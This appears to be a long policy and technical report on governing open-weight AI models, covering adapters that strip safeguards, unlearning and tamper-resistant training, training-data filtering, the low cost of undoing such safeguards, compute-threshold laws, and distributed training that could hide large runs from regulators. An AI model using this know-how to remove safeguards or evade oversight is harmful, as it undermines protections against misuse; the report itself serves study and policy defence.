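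Workload monitoring may therefore help to enforce rules on pretraining, and perhaps on the rare modification that crosses the one-third threshold. Even in these cases, regulators currently have to trust the companies' own figures. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify reported training computation.

### When someone publishes only an adapter

Someone who fine-tunes the example model to ignore its safeguards can publish only the rank-16 adapter, a file of about 400 megabytes. On a 100-megabit connection, the adapter downloads in about half a minute, while the 16-bit model takes three hours. Anyone who already has the base model can then use the modified version.

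The EU's rules for general-purpose models would probably not apply to the uploader. The European Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, and regards the uploader, not the repository, as the provider. But an adapter doesn't work without a base model, so a court might not consider it a model. If the court treated the two as one modified model, the training would still be far below the one-third compute threshold. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, the uploader could become a provider because of the risk, but that would help only if the authorities could identify the person.

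Purpose-based laws come closer to covering fine-tuning. The EU's ban on sexual imagery covers AI systems, which need other components besides a model, such as an interface. An adapter made to produce such imagery might therefore fall outside the ban until someone built it into an app. A UK bill described by Williams and colleagues targeted models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. That wording fits an adapter better, since the file contains only the optimisation.

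The download site is probably the best place for a check. It can load the adapter onto the base model, ask a standard set of questions and compare the answers with the base model's own. If each test produced a million tokens and cost $8.50, the price calculated earlier for Kimi K3 with 64 users, testing 100,000 adapters would cost $850,000, which is affordable for a large site but not for a volunteer project. The tests would miss an adapter that misbehaves only in response to a particular phrase.

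An uploader could also merge the adapter into the base model and publish the result as a complete model. A site with a copy of the base model could subtract its parameters from those of the merged model. If the merged model had not been quantised, the difference would be close to the low-rank change that the adapter made, so the site could compare it with adapters it had already removed. Quantising the merged model would make the comparison harder, because the rounding errors could be larger than the adapter's change.

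These checks would make harmful adapters harder to find and would protect people who download one by mistake. Like takedowns of whole models, they wouldn't reach copies that people already had or sent to each other directly. An adapter's effect would still depend on the base model. Removing the model's refusals would reveal little about a dangerous subject if the model contained little information on it.

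## Safeguards built into the weights before release

Before releasing weights, a developer can limit which requests the model will answer or what it knows. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Unlearning suppresses particular knowledge after pretraining. Data filtering removes the relevant texts before pretraining, so the model never learns from them. Further training can in principle reverse any of these measures, but some withstand much more training than others.

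Safeguards built into the weights are downloaded with the model, unlike a host's filters and account checks. A developer can also publish a separate classifier alongside the weights, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, such additions help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. But users can run the model without the classifier, whereas they have to change the model itself to remove a safeguard in its parameters.

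### What remains after refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge. For example, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that the Yi model's internal activity distinguished political content from other text, but the model didn't censor any of it. Recognising a topic and declining to discuss it are separate, so training can add or remove refusal without affecting recognition.

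Unlearning aims deeper. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the numbers that a layer of the model computes for a passage of text, h. It picks a random direction, u, and trains the model to reduce

loss = |h(target text) − c × u|² + α × |h(other text) − h₀(other text)|²

Here h₀ is what the original model computed, and c and α are constants. The first part scrambles the model's processing of the unwanted subject, and the second leaves its processing of everything else unchanged.

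Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested RMU and similar methods for the AI company Reflection. They wanted a method that a developer could apply after an evaluation finds a dangerous ability. They used subjects such as geography and the programming language Perl as harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, and ran the tests on public models with up to 8 billion parameters.

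They first trained a Qwen model to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 in the test. They then had a small model suggest possible answers and asked the Qwen model whether each was right. When the right answer was on the list, the Qwen model picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. This shows that the facts were still in the model, although the method gave little practical advantage because the small model did about as well on its own. RMU did no better, since the versions with the deepest edits still recognised every correct answer, and all 24 versions damaged other abilities more than the researchers had allowed.

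When Proud and Fram edited a single layer to remove a model's Perl ability, they could stop at the intended loss without harming other skills, but fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability. When they edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, which left almost no room to stop at the intended loss.

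Small edits can also be lost when the developer saves the model. Training software usually keeps parameters at 32 bits, while published files often use 16, and rounding to the common 16-bit format erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a parameter's value. In two early runs, the unlearning effect was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version in training. A developer therefore has to test the file it will publish, as with quantised copies. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after pretraining can't, on its own, currently support the safety case for an open-weight release.

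### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare the model for what users may do to it. Ordinary unlearning reduces the unwanted ability in the model as it stands. Tamper-resistant training reduces the ability that the model would have after further training. If θ stands for the model's parameters and F(θ) for the parameters after a simulated fine-tuning run, the developer adjusts θ to reduce

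loss = error on ordinary text with θ + λ × unwanted ability with F(θ)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the model.
2. Fine-tune the copy briefly on the unwanted subject.
3. Measure how much of the unwanted ability the copy has gained.
4. Adjust the original so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

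Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a prominent early safeguard of this kind, in 2024. Later tests found that it gave limited protection and greatly reduced the model's general ability. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a published TAR version of Meta's Llama 3 8B in *TamperBench*. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and searched for the changes that raised this score most without reducing the model's general ability by more than a tenth. The highest harmfulness score was 0.76 for the TAR version and 0.88 for the ordinary model. Even before tampering, the TAR version scored about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

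All 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, including five with special defences, reached 0.74 or higher. Smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of tests while preserving general ability.

A defence can still work against limited tampering. When the researchers allowed at most 64 training steps and made 2% of the data harmful, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's score after fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07. Without those limits, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the two defences they tested this way.

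A claim of tamper resistance means little unless it states how much modification the safeguard can withstand. Proud and Fram set two conditions. The safeguard may reduce the model's other abilities by at most ε, and the unwanted ability must stay below a level τ after any modification within a budget B, however the tester phrases the question. Developers of defences tend to report resistance to more modification than outside testers find. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, while the best result confirmed by outside testers was several hundred steps.

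### How "Deep Ignorance" filtered the training data

A model that never learned a subject has nothing to recover, so anyone who wants the ability has to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep out biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Their filter works as follows:

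1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject and lists their key terms.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training data, which clears more than 90% of them.
3. A small classifier, trained on examples of wanted and unwanted text, reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a set threshold.
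4. The developer trains the model on what is left, repeating some text to reach the same number of tokens.

Training one model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. The classifier added an estimated 0.83% to this compute, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100s.

The most strictly filtered model was trained without any of the documents flagged by the keyword search, which made up 8.4% of the total in the main stage of pretraining. For another model, the classifier checked the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens, which cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier is thus mainly useful for keeping harmless text, though it still removes some of it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents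 it flags are unwanted.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions. On a harder version, in which the model rates each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

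The filtered models also resisted further training on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the longest run tested. That is more than ten times what the best post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. Filtering could therefore also help companies that customise a model avoid weakening its safeguards by accident.

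A developer has to choose what to filter from the training data before it knows what the finished model can do. If tests at the end show that the filter missed too much, the developer may have to repeat the whole training run. Filtering also cannot fix a model that is already public.

### Where filtering falls short

OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss with less success. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data was not reduced. After training both models in the same way to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

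This result doesn't contradict "Deep Ignorance", because halving a dataset still leaves a model much to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they could find. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways that hide an effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if twice as much biology text made little difference, adding more to gpt-oss afterwards may not help a misuser quickly either, which would be an advantage.

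Filtered models can still use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well on them when given the abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences held when the testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Someone running the model privately can connect it to a search tool or give it documents, so filtering protects best when the information is hard to find. If it is easy to find, a person could also look it up without the model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than novices in their own field, so a model that lacks the filtered knowledge may also search less well, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

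Some unwanted behaviour doesn't depend on specialised facts. In other studies, filtering toxic text out of the training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of that data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything.

It is unclear how well filtering training data would work for cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and Bengio and colleagues note that the coding ability customers value can also help attackers. A filter could remove texts about attacks and keep ordinary code, but a strong programming model might work out much of what was removed. Casper and colleagues list both problems as open questions.

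Proud and Fram's Perl experiments suggest that neighbouring skills may be hard to separate. In three of five runs, the model lost too much of its ability in Bash, another language, before it had lost the intended amount of Perl. This happened in every one of five later runs that included Bash among the skills to preserve. These were edits to finished models, so filtering might be more precise. But even a precise filter would disadvantage defenders. When Hugging Face analysed the July 2026 intrusion, it needed a model that could interpret real attack commands.

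### Newer methods that act during pretraining

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a way to filter individual words and phrases from pretraining data. If an article about a flood contains one paragraph on treating cholera, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. A token filter replaces only the medical words with a marker and doesn't train the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with one 7,000th of the training compute. With document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. These ratios indicate how little medicine the filtered models learned in pretraining, not how much fine-tuning it would take to teach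 them afterwards.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when token filtering has limited what it knows about that subject. After the same refusal training, the model with medical words removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered other questions. The document-filtered model refused medical and other questions at similar rates.

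To deal with mistakes in labelling, Shilov and colleagues reserve a small group of parameters for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as unwanted changes only these parameters, and text labelled as safe trains the model with them switched off. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Unwanted text that nobody labelled also tends to change mainly these parameters, so this step removes much of what the model learned from it. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. It could also give a developer two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for publication.

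*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) takes a similar approach with an already pretrained mixture-of-experts model, moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can delete. After deletion, the model still answered 64% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and the researchers needed a further clean-up step to remove the remaining knowledge. Because this step also happens after pretraining, it may be as easy to reverse as other unlearning.

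*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the largest gain in resistance. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step in the opposite direction on the medical text that filtering removed, which makes the model worse at predicting such text. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained with filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. General text prediction hardly suffered, but performance on biology questions fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

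The table compares how much fine-tuning each method withstood, with document filtering in the same study set to 1.

| Study | Unlearning with RMU | Document filtering | Token filtering | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 0.15 | 1 | – | 1.1 (removable parameters) |
| Rathi and Radford | 0.7 | 1 | 9 | – |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.5 (on a filtered model) | 1 | 2.2 | 20 (suppression) |

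The advantage of filtering over unlearning ranges from 1.5 times in Rathi and Radford's study to more than ten times in "Deep Ignorance", partly because the studies measured different things. "Deep Ignorance" counted correct answers to test questions, while the three studies in the table measured how well a model predicted text.

Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to recover, hundreds of times more than Glarou and Jaggi's did. A 20-fold improvement can still be small in absolute terms. Training a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP by the 6N rule, or half a minute on one GPU at the rate assumed earlier. Nobody has yet published such a test on a model large enough to be dangerous.

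### What cost would matter, and to whom

Since anyone with enough compute can train a new model from scratch, no change to the weights can make an ability impossible to acquire. Proud and Fram therefore aim to make recovering an ability as difficult as possible without destroying useful skills, and Casper and colleagues say that safeguards can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". This standard is reasonable, since locks and passwords work the same way, but it needs to specify how much difficulty is enough and for whom.

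Even the most durable safeguards so far cost little in computing to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in "Deep Ignorance" would take about ten GPU-hours, or $50, for someone who already had suitable data. They also trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out all viral proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. This figure covers only computing, because the researchers already had the removed sequences.

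The cost of restoring filtered knowledge to a much larger language model is uncertain. If a developer filtered a model like Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, and recovery again took 305 million tokens, the training would require 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. This would cost about $260 at the speed and the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, or about $9,000 at a tenth of that speed and Spheron's November price. The number of tokens needed could also change with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took a larger share of the pretraining tokens in bigger protein models, while Rathi and Radford found that bigger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute.

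Data may be a bigger obstacle than computation. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make. They think collecting good material for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to get. Someone who can recognise and assemble such material probably knows much of the subject already and has less to gain from the model. Filtering therefore hinders novices most, and they are also the people a capable model would help most.

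A safeguard that takes even a little effort to remove is enough to stop a casual user until someone else removes it and publishes the modified model, as people have already done with thousands of models. Its protection then depends on how much work removal takes for the first person willing to do it. Refusals protect poorly because removing them takes so little work. Filtering knowledge out of the training data works better because the first person also needs the missing data to restore it, but once a restored copy is public, the protection ends for everyone who can run the model.

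A skilled individual could pay a few hundred to a few thousand dollars for computation, so only the data would be an obstacle. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical skill, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. A $200,000 dataset would not stop such a well-funded group, though finding experts might delay it and recruiting them would risk discovery. A state can employ its own scientists and use its own secret research, so the added cost would hardly matter.

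Filtering one model's training data also makes misuse harder only up to a point, because a misuser can switch to a comparable unfiltered model when that is easier. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, it found that on most biology tests at least one of them already scored about as well. Stricter filtering of gpt-oss would therefore have done little to stop someone willing to use one of those models instead.

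## Controls on large training runs

Developers can voluntarily filter training data and test safeguards, but competition gives them reasons to cut this work short. A government can require the work during training, before there are finished weights to copy. The case for intervening at this stage depends on how much a large run costs, how many organisations can afford one and whether outsiders can detect it.

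### What a large run needs

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why governments chose to regulate training. Larger pretraining runs reliably produced more capable models, and they needed scarce chips and energy that regulators could track. Rules could therefore target a few rich companies and leave everyone else alone. Regulators could also use a model's planned computation to estimate roughly how capable it would be before it was trained, although Caputo notes that some abilities appeared unexpectedly.

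The table shows what training runs of different sizes require, using the earlier rates of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and $2 an hour for each GPU. The assumed power draw is 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the server and cooling.

| Computation | GPUs to finish in 90 days | Rent | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (the 70-billion-parameter example) | 2,000 | $9 million | 3 MW |
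| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | $14 million | 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $140 million | 45 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | $1.4 billion | 450 MW |

These figures exclude staff, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come before a final run. Even so, whether only a few organisations can afford a large run depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Very few could afford a run of 10^27 FLOP, but thousands of companies could afford one costing $14 million.

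Outsiders can detect data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove and estimated that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fans and water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that the buildings were operating.

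Such images show a site's capacity but not what its chips are computing. By the figures above, a run of 10^25 FLOP lasting 90 days would use less than 2% of Horinger's power. Ansari adds that no published study measures how often power monitoring would misclassify other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training. To learn about a particular run, a regulator still needs the developer or the cloud company to report it.

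### What the rules require in December 2026

The main rules in Europe and the United States all use a compute threshold, and none of them requires permission to train.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Reporting | Testing | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the Commission; report serious incidents | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Protect the model from theft |
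| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the government about large runs | Share safety test results | Describe how the weights are protected |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model; report incidents within 15 days | Assess catastrophic risks under the company's own framework | Explain how the company secures unreleased weights |
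| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois' AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Much as in California | Much as in California |

**The European Union** presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it crosses the threshold. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that even a model they never release may fall under the Act.

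Since enforcement began in August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). But Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

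Companies still lack an official technical standard to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. The Commission points companies to a voluntary code of practice, but unlike following a standard, following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied.

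**The United States** had a federal reporting rule for large training runs from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, leaving regulation to the states. The rule also covered data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s.

California's law applies once a company starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its heaviest duties cover only companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but they choose their own tests and danger levels. They must also publish a report on each new model by the day they deploy it. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. A developer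 can publish the report and the weights on the same day, which leaves no time for anyone to object before the release.

Amendments brought New York's act closer to California's. They copied California's framework requirements and its definition of catastrophic risk (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). They also let New York's financial regulator write and enforce further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March (Davis Polk, 2026).

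Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and that developers must publish a redacted copy of each audit. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small compared with the $140 million rent for a run at the threshold, so the audit's effect on a company's reputation may matter more.

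Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws amount to a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. The standard may not last. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes a December 2025 presidential order against state AI laws. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 that would have allowed federal law to override them for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC argues neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, and that the group has contested every attempt to do so since December 2025.

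Kimi K3 probably falls below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in all three state laws. With 104 billion active parameters, it needed about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP for each training token, so pretraining would have crossed the EU's threshold at 16 trillion tokens and the states' at 160 trillion. Caputo wrote in 2025 that leading models used about 15 trillion tokens, and cited an estimate that the world's supply of text is around 300 trillion. Later training also counts, but it would have had to use several times as much computation as pretraining for Kimi K3 to reach 10^26 FLOP.

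Supporters of these laws can answer that transparency was meant as a first step. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to put only modest duties on the companies covered, but a less convincing reason to leave out a leading open model.

### A fixed threshold when training gets cheaper

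Developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability, because algorithms and training data improve. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite estimates that the requirement falls two- to sixfold a year. At threefold, which is within that range, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take

10^25 ÷ 3³ = 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

in three years. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate.

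| Yearly fall | Computation after three years | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | $510,000 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | $64,000 |

Even if the EU's threshold perfectly separated dangerous models from harmless ones when the Act was published in July 2024, at the middle rate a developer could train an equally dangerous model by July 2027 with a twenty-seventh of the computation, far below the threshold. The Commission could lower the threshold to match, but the rule would then no longer single out a few rich companies, because the new threshold would be close to the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission associates with general-purpose models of any kind.

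The computation used for the largest models is also growing, by a factor of four to five each year according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. Over three years that is a factor of 64 to 125, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the best. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues therefore recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances makes sense for a regulator that wants to examine each new level of ability, but one that wants to keep a particular ability scarce would have to keep lowering it.

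Raising it is the more workable choice, because the first developer to reach a new ability usually still needs an unusually large run. The threshold then gives the government some warning before cheaper versions appear. If someone has a fraction 1/G of the leader's computation, and the requirement falls by a factor of R each year, the warning lasts

years = log G ÷ log R

A developer with a tenth of the computation would need 2.1 years to catch up at the threefold rate, 3.3 years at the twofold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. Distillation can shorten these times considerably.

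The Commission can update its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from January 2027. The state legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

A more basic objection is that training computation is a poor measure of danger. Hooker, cited by Ansari, argues that its relationship to risk is unstable and that more computation doesn't always mean more risk. In reply, Ansari proposes using the threshold as a first filter to decide which models need closer tests. This filter is usable before training, when there is no model to test, because the company already knows its planned FLOP. It still misses dangerous models below the threshold unless the regulator has another way to find them.

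### Using more computation for each answer

A model can also improve without further training if it spends more computation on each answer. It can reason for longer, or write many answers and choose the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests

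effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pretraining + 0.7 × extra powers of ten of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference therefore has an effective training compute of 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its actual training compute is still a tenth of the EU's threshold, however much inference it uses.

Using 10,000 times the normal amount of compute per answer is affordable for a few important questions. A normal answer of 1,000 tokens takes the 70-billion-parameter model 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, so 10,000 times that is 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. One GPU could do that in about an hour for $2, or perhaps $20 if it ran inefficiently. A million such answers would cost at least $2 million.

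Ord's example is probably near the upper limit of what was possible in 2025. With many techniques, more inference eventually stopped helping, and getting past that point took substantial research. The gains are largest when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or when the task would take a person a long time. More inference helps little when the task requires an obscure fact that the model never learned.

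Ord argues that heavy reliance on inference would make open-weight models less valuable and less dangerous, because every user would have to pay for the computation. This argument is strongest for harms that need many agents. If an attack depends on solving one difficult problem, having to spend $20 or even $20,000 on inference is a weak obstacle.

Ord points out that a legal threshold on training compute regulates a model, but one that also counted inference would have to regulate how each person uses it. For a published model, such a threshold would face all the difficulties of limiting inference. Ord suggests instead a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models given extra training to benefit from long reasoning. This rule would be more complicated, but a regulator could apply it before release.

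Laboratories can also use large amounts of inference during training. Ord gives the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which searched through thousands of possible continuations to find stronger moves than its network chose by itself, then trained the network to predict those moves without the search. Repeating this cycle improved the moves the network could choose without searching. A language model could improve in a similar way on tasks where it can check its own work. This computation happens inside the laboratory before release, so a training rule can count it if the law includes it and the developer reports it honestly.

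Ansari lists four ways around a threshold, all identified by Pistillo and Villalobos. One is inference, and the others are fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, and adding parameters to a trained model. Regulators can respond to the last three by adding the computation used to train the earlier models to the total. California's law partly does this by counting the original run along with a developer's later changes. Such a rule works only if the later developer knows how the original model was trained, and it doesn't help if the combined total is still below the threshold.

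### Training spread over many sites

How visible a large training run is depends partly on where the chips are. Developers put the machines in one building with very fast connections because they normally exchange gradients at every update. Sending the 280 gigabytes of gradients for the 70-billion-parameter example over an ordinary one-gigabit internet connection takes 37 minutes, so a million updates would take about 70 years.

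Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of updates and then share only the combined change. If the sites exchanged data once every 500 updates, the transfers would take 52 days instead of 70 years. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce that to about a week. Exchanging data less often could lower the model's quality, because the sites' copies diverge between exchanges.

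The largest openly documented training run over the ordinary internet by the spring of 2026 was probably the one that trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6N rule, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. Companies with private fibre connections can spread much larger runs across data centres, as Google did in 2023 with its first Gemini Ultra model. But such a company is easy to identify, so spreading its training doesn't hide it from a regulator.

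A developer that wants to stay hidden is harder to control because it can divide a training run among many sites. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP divided among 100 sites needs only 32 GPUs at each, or four ordinary machines, which no cloud company would find unusual. At 10^27 FLOP, each site would need 3,200 GPUs. Distributed training is therefore a much greater threat to the EU's present threshold than to controls on the very largest runs. A shared reporting system in which cloud companies compare customers would help with runs of both sizes, but a developer could still spread its work across countries that don't take part.

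### Developers abroad and the control of chips

A threshold binds only developers against whom the government can enforce it. The EU's rules also cover foreign companies that put models on the European market, including by publishing weights. The possible fines matter less to a company that gives its weights away and earns its money outside Europe than to one with European customers.

Controls on chips do not depend on the developer's cooperation. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These restrictions come closer than any other measure in use to requiring permission to train, because a seller may need a government licence to supply a developer with the hardware.

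There is good evidence that export controls have left China short of computing power. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s in operation (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer and weaker chips. They think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

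Chinese laboratories have nevertheless published strong open models such as Kimi K3, and Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models this year at only four months. If computation alone determined the lag, a 14-fold disadvantage should produce a delay of 2.4 years at the threefold yearly rate of improvement and almost 18 months at the sixfold rate.

A country can have much less computing power than another and still have enough for one large run. If all of Horinger's operating chips trained a single model at the rates assumed above, they would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, compared with two and a half days for Colossus 2. The American company would have far more capacity for experiments and customers, but the difference doesn't prevent the Chinese company from training a model of that size. At 10^27 FLOP the gap becomes a serious obstacle, since Horinger would need almost a year and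 Colossus 2 less than a month.

Chinese companies also get computing power from foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that these services will give them access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's operating capacity. It is also more than the combined power of all the Ascend 910C chips that Cottier and Bye estimate Huawei had sold by March, which is equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. Comparing only data centres inside China therefore exaggerates Chinese companies' disadvantage.

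Some of these sources may now be closing. According to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), Chinese companies relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models, and in November Washington and the American laboratories acted against all three. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from three to six months to nine months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also puts the possible gap at nine months. The delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 fits these forecasts, but a few weeks is too short a time to judge the new measures.

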